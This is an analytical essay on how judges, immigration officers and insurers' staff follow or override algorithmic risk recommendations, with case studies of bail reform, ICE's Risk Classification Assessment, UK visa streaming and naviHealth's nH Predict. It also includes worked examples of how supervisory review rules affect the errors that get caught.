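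Allowing for this, she concludes that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40%, again in relative terms, for people near the cutoff. She also found that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a "low risk" label could give judges almost no new information about them.

A recommendation can have a large effect on bail decisions without greatly reducing the jail population, since some defendants pay money bail and go free. Stevenson and Doleac found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. A researcher who studied only jail numbers could therefore conclude that the recommendation had little effect on decisions, and one who studied only bail decisions could overstate how much it changed for defendants.

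Albright's explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a mistake when they follow a recommendation. Suppose a judge considers a release that ends in a new crime four times as bad as demanding bail. The judge will then release people whose risk is below 1 in 4, or 25%. If a recommendation to release shifts a third of the blame to whoever wrote the policy, a bad release is only 2.67 times as bad for the judge, and the limit rises to 37.5%. The judge will now release someone with a 30% risk, even though the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

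Albright's model provides a way to test this idea. Judges already had the risk level, so if recommendations worked only by informing them, the policy should not have affected bail, but it had a large effect. Albright describes the results as "consistent with" reduced liability, and she is right to be cautious because other explanations also fit. Judges may have read the policy as a signal of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to go along with a default.

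Elections provide a second piece of evidence about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges who face competitive partisan elections, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. An approaching election makes a bad release more embarrassing but does not change the tool's information. But a nervous judge might detain more high-risk people before an election even without a recommendation.

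Accidental errors in recommendations can also provide a comparison. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines in which arithmetic mistakes made recommendations too high or too low, and sentences rose or fell accordingly. The Allegheny scoring fault allowed a similar comparison. By contrast, ICE changed its tool's risk predictions and recommendations together in 2017, so Albright says that nobody can separate their effects.

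### Advice that fits a stereotype

An average effect can hide that officials follow the tool more often for some people than for others. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person. For example, an officer might accept a recommendation to detain a young immigrant but question the same recommendation for a retired teacher.

Comparing override rates for the two groups isn't enough to detect this, since the officer may treat them differently without any tool. The test is whether the advice has a larger effect on one group:

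selective adherence = effect of the advice when it fits the stereotype − effect of the same advice when it doesn't

Survey experiments are a practical way to test whether a recommendation changed a decision, because the researcher can keep a file identical and change only the person's background and the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three such experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. To test whether people generally defer to machines, they told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype, whether it came from a machine or a person. The third experiment used civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which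 the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used a discriminatory risk system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These experiments don't show that civil servants ignore advice, because people who deferred equally to an algorithm and a human expert would produce the same result on the first test. The cases were also hypothetical, and participants didn't have to answer to a manager for their decisions.

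In Dane County, the PSA may have affected men and women differently. With the printout, the judge demanded cash bail from 16% of women instead of 21%, while the figure for men rose from 26% to 28%. Imai and colleagues found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. Selective adherence could produce this pattern if the judge already thought men were more dangerous. But only 400 of the arrested people were women, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive at most. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

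### How far the findings reach

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They point to the null result in Dane County and to signs that the influence of Virginia's tool shrank over time. They also cite a laboratory study in which participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. An older review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration but rated more than half of those studies at serious risk of bias.

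"Modest" fairly describes the results in Dane County and those in Texas after the first two months. It fits Kentucky less well, and the review cites neither Albright nor Sloan and colleagues. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their search was not systematic and may have missed work.

The claim about over-reliance is harder to support with average effects on agreement. Suppose that showing officers a tool's advice leads them to adopt 30 wrong recommendations they would otherwise have avoided, and to reject 30 correct ones they would otherwise have matched. The agreement rate stays the same, but the office makes 60 more mistakes. Error rates are better evidence because these mistakes would raise them. Dane County's error rate did not rise measurably, though a small increase could have gone undetected.

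The review covers only criminal courts, and its evidence comes from judges, who can disagree with a tool more easily than most officials because they have no line manager. The Dutch experiments suggest that other officials are not especially prone to defer to algorithms, but the experiments did not reproduce the workload or supervision those officials face. If Albright is right that recommendations work partly by shifting blame, an officer who must explain every override to a supervisor has more reason to follow the tool than the judges in these studies did.

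## How officers and supervisors at US immigration enforcement responded to their tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people whom the US government is trying to deport. It can choose to release many of them while an immigration court considers their cases. Like bail judges, ICE officers weigh the risks that the person will fail to appear or will commit a crime. Unlike a bail judge, an ICE officer has a supervisor who reviews the decision and can change it.

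ICE piloted its tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, in July 2012 and introduced it nationwide in January 2013, after a 2009 review of immigration detention had recommended risk assessment. According to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), ICE was tracking more than 1.8 million people in removal proceedings and had money for 34,000 detention beds. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) quotes a budget document in which ICE said it wanted to "focus costly detention space on criminal and priority aliens".

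### From the interview to the final decision

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes the assessment in four parts. An officer first interviews the person and records any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child. The tool then checks whether the law requires detention regardless of risk, as it does after certain convictions and for most people with a final removal order. Detention was mandatory in about 35% of the New York office's cases. For everyone else, the law lets ICE detain the person, set a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions. Regulations require ICE to consider each of these cases individually.

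The other two parts score public safety risk and flight risk. The public safety score depends on the number and seriousness of a person's offences and how long ago they occurred. Much of this information comes automatically from an FBI database. The flight-risk score originally depended on factors such as family ties, length of residence, a stable address, work authorisation and having a lawyer. The tool converts each score to low, medium or high, then looks up the recommendation for that pair of levels.

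At the start there were four possible recommendations:

- detain without bond
- detain, but allow release on a bond of a stated amount
- release, with or without supervision
- leave the decision to a supervisor

The tool recommended release for people at low risk on both scales and referred many people with a medium rating to a supervisor. For people at high risk on both scales, it originally recommended detention with bond, and later detention without bond.

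The officer must then say whether she agrees with the recommendation and give reasons if she doesn't, so agreeing takes less writing. Whether or not she agrees, a supervisor reads the recommendation and her comments and makes the final decision. If the tool refers a case, it gives no recommendation for the officer to agree with or the supervisor to override.

### Disagreement under the Obama administration

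*The Human Factor*, a working paper by Koulish and Calvo (2019), analyses 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. It compares how often officials disagreed with the tool in cases it rated low or high risk to public safety, using the version in force around each presidential election.

| Version of the tool | Election | Disagreement, low-risk cases | Disagreement, high-risk cases | Gap |
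|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2012 | 32.6% | 17.8% | 14.9 points |
| 6.3 | 2016 | 20.3% | 1.7% | 18.6 points |

By 2016, officials had almost stopped disagreeing with the tool about high-risk people but still disagreed with it in a fifth of low-risk cases. The caption to one of the paper's charts swaps two figures, giving 20.3% for high-risk cases under version 2.3 and 17.8% for low-risk cases under version 6.3. The figures above come from the paper's regression tables, where the sample sizes and standard errors are consistent only with the reverse. Either way, disagreement is higher for low-risk cases.

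It's less clear who was disagreeing. According to a footnote, the paper's measure of "officers' dissent" covers objections by both officers and supervisors, but chiefly means supervisors' overrides. The rates may therefore not show whether a supervisor corrected an officer or backed her.

The rates also don't show which way officials disagreed. Someone rated low risk to public safety might be a high flight risk, so the tool could recommend detention and an official who disagreed might have released them. The direction is clearer at the extremes. The tool recommended release for people at low risk on both scales, so an official who disagreed could only be harsher. Disagreeing with a recommendation of detention without bond meant being more lenient, and by 2016 hardly any officials were more lenient towards people rated high risk to public safety.

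Koulish and Calvo tried to separate the officials' attitudes from differences in the cases. They used a standard method from labour economics, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap between two averages in two:

y_low − y_high = (x_low − x_high) × ρ_high + (ρ_low − ρ_high) × x_low

Here y is the rate of disagreement, x is some feature of the case or the office, and ρ is how strongly officials respond to that feature. Suppose x averages 10 in low-risk cases and 5 in high-risk ones, and each unit of x adds 2 percentage points of disagreement in low-risk cases and 1 point in high-risk ones. Disagreement is then 20% in low-risk cases and 5% in high-risk ones. Of the 15-point gap, 5 points come from the difference in x and 10 from the difference in how strongly officials respond to it.

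In the real data, the case and office features accounted for 10.2 of the 14.9 points in the first version and 8.7 of the 18.6 in the later one. Koulish and Calvo call the remainder, which grew from 4.7 to 9.9 points, "punitive bias". Their method cannot show that all of it is bias, because the remainder also includes the effect of anything they left out of the model, including what officers learned in interviews.

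Changes over time within one version of the tool, when the scoring rules stayed fixed, are better evidence that attitudes mattered. In the year after the 2012 election, overall disagreement fell from 30% to just over 15%, perhaps because staff were getting used to a new tool. As the 2016 election approached, it rose from about 4% to almost 14%. Familiarity can't explain the rise, but changes in the cases might explain some of it, since more people with a high flight risk and a low public safety risk were entering the system.

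On Monday 26 September 2016, the union representing ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officials had been disagreeing with about 26% of the tool's low-risk safety ratings that month. The rate rose to 43.5% on Tuesday and 53.1% on Wednesday. The timing suggests that the endorsement contributed to the rise, but the size of any effect is uncertain. The increase covers only two days, and the paper's statistical model of the same weeks puts disagreement in low-risk cases at 7.4%, which is hard to reconcile with 26%.

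### Editing the tool to fit its users

HSToday, a news outlet covering homeland security, reported the DHS inspector general's count for the first 17 months. Officers overrode the tool in 49,861 of 228,095 cases, or 21.9%. Excluding the 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation, the rate was 26.8%. The inspector general concluded that the tool was time-consuming and "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

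ICE responded to the overrides by changing the tool. According to Koulish and Calvo, headquarters told field offices in January 2014 that it was altering the scoring to match the agency's priorities and the decisions staff were making. It intended to reduce how often supervisors "need to override" the tool. One change gave more weight to criminal records, so the tool rated fewer people as low risk. Koulish and Evans add that ICE judged how well the tool worked by how often staff overrode it.

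An agency can lower its override rate without changing whom it detains. Suppose a tool rates 100 people low risk and recommends releasing them all. Supervisors detain the 40 who have an old shoplifting conviction and release the rest. The designers then raise the score for shoplifting, so the tool rates those 40 medium risk and recommends detaining them. The override rate falls from 40% to zero, even though supervisors have made the same decisions. But a supervisor who wants to release one of the 40 now has to override the tool, whereas before the change she could have followed its recommendation.

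Editing a tool to match its users' decisions can be justified. The supervisors might have noticed, for example, that people with shoplifting convictions often miss court. This can be tested by checking what happens to people who are released. It can't be tested with the override rate, because judging the tool by that rate assumes that the staff's decisions are correct.

Koulish and Calvo (2021) report in *The Human Factor*, the journal version of their research, that larger gaps between disagreement over low-risk and high-risk cases led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. Some edits instead followed new enforcement priorities, summed up as "felons, not families", which President Obama announced in November 2014. ICE rewrote the scoring to fit them in February 2015, making flight risk depend mainly on when a person had entered the country. Someone who had arrived in March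 2014 and had a lawyer, a stable address and relatives nearby might still have been rated a low flight risk in January 2015. From February they could not be, because the new rules treated anyone who had entered after 1 January 2014 as a recent arrival.

Drug possession, previously a low-severity offence, now led to a medium public safety rating. ICE loosened the scoring in one respect by no longer counting most traffic offences, including driving without a licence. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the first article to publish the scoring method, argues that ICE had stopped measuring risk when it tied detention to enforcement policy.

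In February 2015, ICE also removed the tool's recommendation to set a bond. In New York, the tool had recommended bond in 26% of cases in 2013, and officials set one in 22%. In 2014, it recommended bond in 15% of cases, and officials set one in 14%. In 2016, the tool never recommended bond, and officials set one in only one of 1,524 cases, although they still had the power to do so.

### The change of 5 June 2017

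By June 2017, release was the only lenient recommendation the tool could still make, and it recommended release only for people at low risk on both scales. On 5 June, under the Trump administration, ICE removed that recommendation too. Hausman (2025) studied how officers and supervisors responded in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*.

At the same time, ICE also reduced referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine of every ten cases. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quoted a spokesman as saying that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". This was formally true, but Hausman wanted to know whether those decisions would stay the same once the tool stopped recommending release.

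After the tool changed, officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, although those recommendations now covered people whom the old version would have recommended for release. A regression discontinuity analysis at the date of the change showed that the share of people released, with or without bond, fell by about half, from around 10% to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the recommendation.

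Hausman reports that, before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of those to detain. By comparison, the judge in Dane County departed from about half of the recommendations for cash bail. Hausman knows of no setting in which judges almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain, and he suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference.

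He also concludes that lower-level officials may do little to adjust how much they rely on a tool when its recommendations change. But officers were already detaining most of the people the tool recommended for release, so much of their later agreement with it may not have been deference. The drop in releases does show that some decisions changed.

The drop may be due as much to the cut in referrals as to the missing release recommendation. If the tool recommended detention in over 90% of cases afterwards, it referred fewer than 10%. Before a two-thirds cut, it would have referred up to about 30%. The following numbers are invented but consistent with these percentages.

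| Recommendation | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave to supervisor | 240 | 72 | 80 | 24 |
| Detain | 710 | 8 | 920 | 22 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **1,000** | **46** |

In this version, supervisors release 30% of referred cases in both periods, yet releases still fall by more than half. Of the original 100 releases, 20 followed a recommendation to release and 72 came through referrals. An agency can therefore reduce releases considerably by leaving fewer cases for supervisors to decide, even if they release the same share of those cases as before.

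### Counting officers and supervisors separately

If supervisors can overturn officers' decisions to release people, the number of people released doesn't show how many people officers decided to release.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide to release | 20 | 30 |
| Supervisors reverse | 5 | 15 |
| People released | 15 | 15 |
| Officers' override rate | 2% | 3% |
| Supervisors' overrule rate | 25% | 50% |
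| Override rate in final decisions | 1.5% | 1.5% |

If supervisors review every release and add none of their own,

share released = officers' override rate × (1 − overrule rate).

That gives 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 in the first year and 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015 in the second. A researcher who saw only the final decisions would conclude that nothing had changed, even though officers had become 50% more likely to disagree with the tool and supervisors had cancelled the whole increase. Hausman found changes in these directions at ICE, where officers came to disagree slightly more often and supervisors overruled more of their releases.

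The overrule rate can double without supervisors becoming stricter. Perhaps the 20 releases in the first year were exceptional cases, such as people who needed surgery, and supervisors reversed 5 of them. In the second year, officers could release 20 more such people, with 5 reversed again, plus 10 ordinary low-risk people whom the tool used to recommend for release. If supervisors reverse all 10 of those additional releases, the overrule rate rises from 25% to 50%, even though they treat the exceptional cases exactly as before.

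Something like this could have happened at ICE, because the June 2017 change added people to the "detain" group. The supervisors' behaviour would still be just as important, because in the example they stopped officers from releasing all 10 low-risk people whom the tool no longer recommended for release. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to compare overrule rates for people with the same risk levels before and after the change.

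### The tool, the orders or the supervisors

Hausman's dates are strong evidence that something on 5 June 2017 led ICE to release fewer people, but what it was is more open to dispute.

ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores along with its recommendations, a difficulty that Albright also raised. An officer who detained someone in July might have been responding to a higher risk level on the screen rather than the recommendation below it, and Hausman says he can't measure the relative importance of the two. His data also lacked demographic information, so he could not test whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

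Another explanation is a change in enforcement policy earlier in the year. In January 2017 President Trump signed an executive order on immigration enforcement, and about three weeks later the Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, told staff to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's record or risk. Koulish and Evans found that disagreement with the tool in New York then rose for people at low risk to public safety, from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. It dropped in June because the tool no longer made the recommendation that staff had been rejecting.

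*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman 2020), which he prepared for a lawsuit, has figures that track the New York office through these months. The table covers only people whom the tool rated low risk on both scales. The two rows for 2017 are calculated by subtracting his yearly counts from his totals up to 5 June.

| Period | People | Tool recommended release | Released | Detained without bond |
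|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 116 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 94 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 66 |
| 1 January – 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 | 123 |
| 6 June – December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 | 85 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 158 |
| January – September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 67 |

In 2016 the New York office released 42% of these people (47 of 113). In the first five months of 2017 it released 20% (31 of 155), although the tool recommended release for 95%. These numbers are small, but the drop is much larger than chance would be likely to produce. After ICE changed the software, the office released 3%. So about half of the fall came before the change, when officials were openly rejecting the tool's recommendations.

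This doesn't refute Hausman's national result, since a memorandum from February can't by itself produce a jump in June. But given the earlier fall, the new version of the tool, in New York at least, confirmed a policy that many officials had already adopted and extended it to the rest. Koulish and Evans also argue that the overrides helped bring about the new version. That would fit ICE's earlier habit of editing the tool to reduce disagreement, although Kelly's instructions could have caused both the overrides and the edit.

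The declaration attributes the change in New York's final decisions to the tool. It also gives a much larger contrast for the office as a whole, which released about 16% of people before 6 June 2017 and under 2% afterwards. But the 16% figure is an average over more than four years, and most of the decline happened in 2015, when releases fell to 6% of all cases from 26% the year before. By early 2017 they were at about 4%. The tool's scoring changed in February 2015, but so did the government's enforcement priorities and probably the mix of people it arrested.

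The national count of detainees is also a poor measure of the tool's effect. The 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, available on Justia, cites news reports that the number of people without a criminal history whom ICE booked into detention tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. But ICE also arrested many more such people that year, so the number in detention would have risen even if officials had kept releasing the same share.

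After June 2017, the tool did not recommend detention for most low-risk people in New York. In 2018 it referred 144 of the 163 low-risk people there to a supervisor without making a recommendation. The office released five of the 163, so supervisors detained at least 139 of the 144 with no recommendation to defer to.

The same comparison for all New York cases suggests that supervisors' own decisions changed well before 2017. In 2014 the tool recommended release for 292 people and referred another 966, and officials released 1,025. Across ICE, officials very rarely overrode recommendations to detain in the years before the 2017 change, so unless New York was an exception, its officials must have released about three-quarters of the people referred. In 2015 the tool referred 381 people and officials released only 116 in all, so at most 30% of the referrals ended in release. By 2018 the share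 was at most 10%. The people referred in 2018 may have differed from those referred in 2014, but those with two low ratings are unlikely to have been much more dangerous.

The New York office may have been unusually strict. Just after the change, about 5% of people nationally were still released, compared with under 2% in New York. If officers elsewhere also almost never overrode recommendations to detain, most of those releases must have come from supervisors deciding cases referred to them.

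The evidence suggests that staff were following their managers as much as the software. A supervisor who believed that headquarters wanted everyone detained would have detained people whom the tool referred and overruled officers who released people against its advice. The tool could still matter in such an office, because changing it is an efficient way to tell thousands of officers what headquarters wants. An officer who notices that the tool no longer recommends release learns something about what headquarters wants, even if she learns nothing about the person whose case she is deciding. Deferring to the tool is then nearly the same as obeying management. Hausman describes the software change as a policy change and recommends that agencies make such changes openly, as they would with a written policy.

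### The New York lawsuits

ICE did not announce the 2017 change, which became widely known through a Reuters investigation the following year. In July 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union requested records about the change under the Freedom of Information Act, and later sued to get them. The New York figures above come from these records.

In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, used the records in a second case, *Velesaca v. Decker*, brought on behalf of people in detention. The Intercept (2020) reported that the suit asked the court to declare ICE's use of the tool illegal and to have humans reassess the people affected. The suit relied on the requirement to consider each case individually, which Koulish and Evans, who analysed the same records, believe ICE was breaking. In 2013 the New York office detained without bond 44% of people rated low risk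 on both scales and 76% of those rated high risk on both. In 2018 the figures were 96% and 99%, so the risk levels made almost no difference to the outcome.

Asking for humans to reassess the detainees implies that the software had been deciding, and much of the public discussion assumed this. According to Hausman's declaration, ICE staff's final decision was detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 97% afterwards. The Intercept reported these percentages as the algorithm's recommendations, but the tool had recommended release for 69% of these people in the earlier period. The NYCLU's own account of the records case says that the program now recommends detention for all immigrants, which overlooks the cases the program referred to supervisors.

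Whether the tool or the supervisors made the decisions affects what a court could usefully order. Supervisors had already reviewed each of the 144 low-risk people referred in 2018, without any recommendation, and had detained nearly all of them. A second review by the same supervisors would probably have had the same result unless ICE also changed its instructions to them. A new human review might have freed many people if staff had only been approving the tool's decisions.

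### The tool since 2020

ICE kept using the tool after the Trump administration left office in 2021, but not consistently. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes an inspector general's audit, released in June 2024, which found that ICE had not assessed 33% of the people it detained. Ten of its 25 field offices completed at least 90% of their required assessments, but nine completed less than 75%. Any override rate from this period excludes the people whom officers detained without running the tool.

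HSToday reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, about 3.5%. Nearly all of those released, 11,608, were classed as high flight risks, and 328 as high risks to public safety. The auditors examined a sample of 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, or 71%.

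Officers and supervisors had both failed to document their reasons for departing from the recommendation, so the supervisor's signature did little to ensure that anyone recorded them. A poor explanation doesn't mean that the release was a mistake. The sample included only people whom ICE had released, so the audit could not find badly explained detentions. An officer who read the results would learn that she may have to explain a decision to release someone, rather than one to detain them.

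Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, argues that artificial intelligence could protect first-level immigration decisions from political interference by taking them out of human hands. He acknowledges that immigration officials overrode ICE's risk tool when it favoured release, or altered it to recommend detention more often. This history is a serious problem for his proposal. Individual officers could not rewrite the scoring, but ICE headquarters could, and did so after enforcement policy changed in 2015 and 2017. Automating the decision would have kept the people who wrote the new recommendations and removed the officers who disagreed with them.

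## Which decisions supervisors review in other organisations

At ICE, a supervisor reads every officer's decision. That takes a lot of staff time, so other organisations send supervisors only some decisions. Which decisions they send determines which mistakes a supervisor can find.

### Four review rules

An organisation can ask supervisors to review:

- every decision
- a random sample of decisions
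- only overrides
- only overrides in one direction, such as releases against a "detain" recommendation

Allegheny's child-welfare hotline applies the last rule to its highest-scoring calls.

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases with two possible decisions each, and its recommendation is wrong in 100 of them. Officers override it 50 times, correcting a wrong recommendation in 30 cases and rejecting a right one in the other 20. That leaves 90 wrong decisions, 70 where officers followed a wrong recommendation and 20 where they overrode a right one. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 overrides are releases, and 16 of those releases are wrong.

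| Supervisors review | Files to read | Errors in those files | Errors left if supervisors fix all they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,000 | 90 | 0 |
| A random sample of 50 | 50 | 4.5 on average | 85.5 on average |
| Only overrides | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Only releases against the recommendation | 40 | 16 | 74 |

A busy manager may choose to review overrides because they are more often wrong. In this office 40% of overrides are wrong, compared with about 7% of the decisions that follow the tool, so a supervisor with time for 50 files finds over four times as many errors among the overrides as in a random sample. But if she reviews only overrides, she never sees the 70 wrong recommendations that officers followed.

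She may also make things worse. If she reverses half of the overrides at random, she undoes 10 of the wrong ones and 15 of the right ones, and the office ends up with 90 − 10 + 15 = 95 errors. In general,

errors left = errors followed + wrong overrides × (1 − a) + right overrides × b,

where a is the share of wrong overrides she reverses and b is the share of right ones. Her review reduces errors only if 20a is greater than 30b, which means she must be more than 1.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong override as a right one. The better the officers are, the harder this gets. If 45 of their 50 overrides were right, she would have to be more than nine times as likely.

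If the supervisor reviews only releases and reverses half of them at random, there are 94 errors in total and 20 more people are in detention. Officers' wrong decisions to detain stand because nobody reviews them.

Checking a random sample finds few errors for the effort, but it is an easy way to learn how often officers follow bad recommendations. In 200 randomly chosen files, a careful supervisor would expect to find about 14 wrong recommendations that officers had followed and 4 mistakes that officers had made themselves. Multiplying these numbers by five gives an estimate for the whole office. An organisation can also combine the rules by checking every override and a few dozen of the other files.

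Reviewing every decision works only if the reviewer examines each case. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a September 2026 article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes a lawsuit over a system at the insurer Cigna. According to the complaint, Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. If that is true, a doctor formally approved each denial but can't have read the files.

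### Red, amber and green visas

In the year to March 2016, UK Visas and Immigration, part of the Home Office, processed about 2.9 million applications to enter the country. In 2015 it began to introduce a "streaming tool" that used a series of yes/no questions to rate each application green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). An entry clearance officer then decided whether to issue the visa. The Home Office updated the tool with data on known immigration abuses, such as people breaking the conditions of earlier visas.

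David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, explains in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) that the office treated the rating much like a recommendation, although it was strictly a forecast. Under the rules he describes, refusing a green application or granting a red one counted as a deviation, and an entry clearance manager had to check it before the applicant heard the result. An officer who wanted to grant a red application needed the manager's approval, which the manager could give orally but had to justify in a record. Some other things, such as a bad immigration record, also triggered a check, but no manager had to review a decision simply because it followed the rating.

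Bolt's figures for visit visas at the Croydon office cover January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Issued | Refused | Deviation from the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | Refusal |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | None |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | Issue |

Croydon's officers departed from nearly half of the red ratings and very few of the green ones. At ICE, by contrast, officers mainly rejected the lenient recommendations. Croydon's officers often issued red applications even though they needed a manager's approval, although this requirement may have stopped them in some cases. The table records only final decisions, so it doesn't show how often managers refused approval or officers decided not to ask for it.

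Officers approved about 13,000 green applications, 55% of the total, and the rules required no check of these. Managers had to review more than 3,600 deviations. Croydon had only five of the eight managers it was supposed to have, so each had about 18 deviations to review per working day in addition to their other work.

Under the office's policy, managers were also meant to pick some finished cases at random and review the whole file. But the policy set no minimum number, and managers at Croydon told the inspectors that they had been unable to review any. When staff are short, an optional check of ordinary decisions is easy to drop because nobody is waiting for the result.

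Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for green applications. He worried about confirmation bias, which he describes as an unconscious reluctance to look for evidence against the rating or to give it proper weight. Time pressure could make this worse. Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications a day. Officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day each for a time in late 2016, which allowed just over three minutes per decision. Bolt recommended that the Home Office change its review rules to deal with the risk of confirmation bias.

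He did not measure the bias, though, and a 96% approval rate can't establish it, because most green applicants may have qualified. Some staff said the ratings were usually correct. More worryingly, when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend those decisions by citing the rating. That defence is circular if the question is whether the officer relied too much on the rating.

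In their main sample, which covered visit and settlement applications from both offices, inspectors disputed 3 of 153 approvals and 11 of 157 refusals, but approvals were harder to check. Under official guidance, officers were to keep no copies of documents when they approved a green application, and to put the justification in a short note instead. Of 40 such notes from approved visit applications at Croydon, 25 were incomplete or generic, and 13 used practically the same paragraph. For 81 of the 409 decisions in all the samples from both offices, inspectors could not confirm from the documents on file that the decision was reasonable. A mistaken green approval would therefore have been unlikely to reach a manager at the time, and hard to find later.

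Officers also had to write more when they concluded that a green-rated application was not low risk than when they followed the rating. UK Visas and Immigration told the inspectors that for a low-risk approval, the officer only had to confirm that the information supported what the applicant had said.

Managers' reviews were supposed to teach officers as well as catch mistakes, but managers often corrected small errors themselves without telling anyone. One officer told the inspectors, "I've never had any feedback, so I assume that all my decisions are correct."

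### From risk ratings to routing

By the time inspectors returned in December 2022, the Home Office had replaced the streaming tool with the Complexity Application Routing Solution. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations* calls it an "interim workflow routing solution".

A tool that only sorts cases by how much work they need doesn't recommend a decision. An officer can approve or refuse a "complex" application without overriding the tool, so a rule that sends overrides to a manager never applies. That removes one source of pressure on officers, but they could still learn to read "complex" as "probably refuse", and no override would be recorded if they did. Reviewing a random sample of decisions would then matter more, because it doesn't depend on anyone disagreeing with the software.

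The Home Office also uses software to help decide what to do about people already in the country. Its tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The campaign group received some documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. In a November 2024 decision on one request, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office quoted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude certain conditions, to suggest the next action that staff might consider. The Home Office said this saves staff from searching for the next suitable case and leaves them more time for casework.

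IPIC therefore affects which files an official opens, as well as what she might do with them. If the rules wrongly leave out someone whose case is ready for a favourable decision, even a supervisor who reviews every decision won't see the mistake, because no official has decided anything about that person yet. To find it, somebody would have to sample from the people the tool did not put forward.

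When a tool does put a case forward, what managers can review depends largely on what the official has to write. ICE officers have to give reasons only when they disagree with their tool's recommendation. If an enforcement tool worked the same way, managers would see why officials rejected recommendations but learn almost nothing about the ones they accepted, which are the ones that lead to enforcement.

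In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner (*ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that the 94-page submission covers IPIC and a second tool, used in reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants, and argues that the Home Office's use of personal data is unlawful. The group attached IPIC manuals for managers and caseworkers, which are good evidence of how officials are supposed to use the tool but can't show how often they reject its recommendations.

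### A target for nursing-home stays

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. When a patient leaves hospital for rehabilitation in a nursing home, the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. Several large insurers have handed this work to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020.

NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier patients in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. A case manager, usually someone with clinical training, gathers the records, runs the tool, and either asks for more care or recommends that payment stop. A physician employed as a medical reviewer makes the final decision.

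Most of what outsiders know about how naviHealth used the nH Predict algorithm comes from three investigations (available on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page) that Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT published in 2023. Internal documents showed that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%.

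The company calculated this over all of a case manager's patients. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay 101. If one of them developed pneumonia and needed 12 extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of 11 days early for the case manager to stay within the limit. According to STAT's description of the calculation, patients who left early did not count against her.

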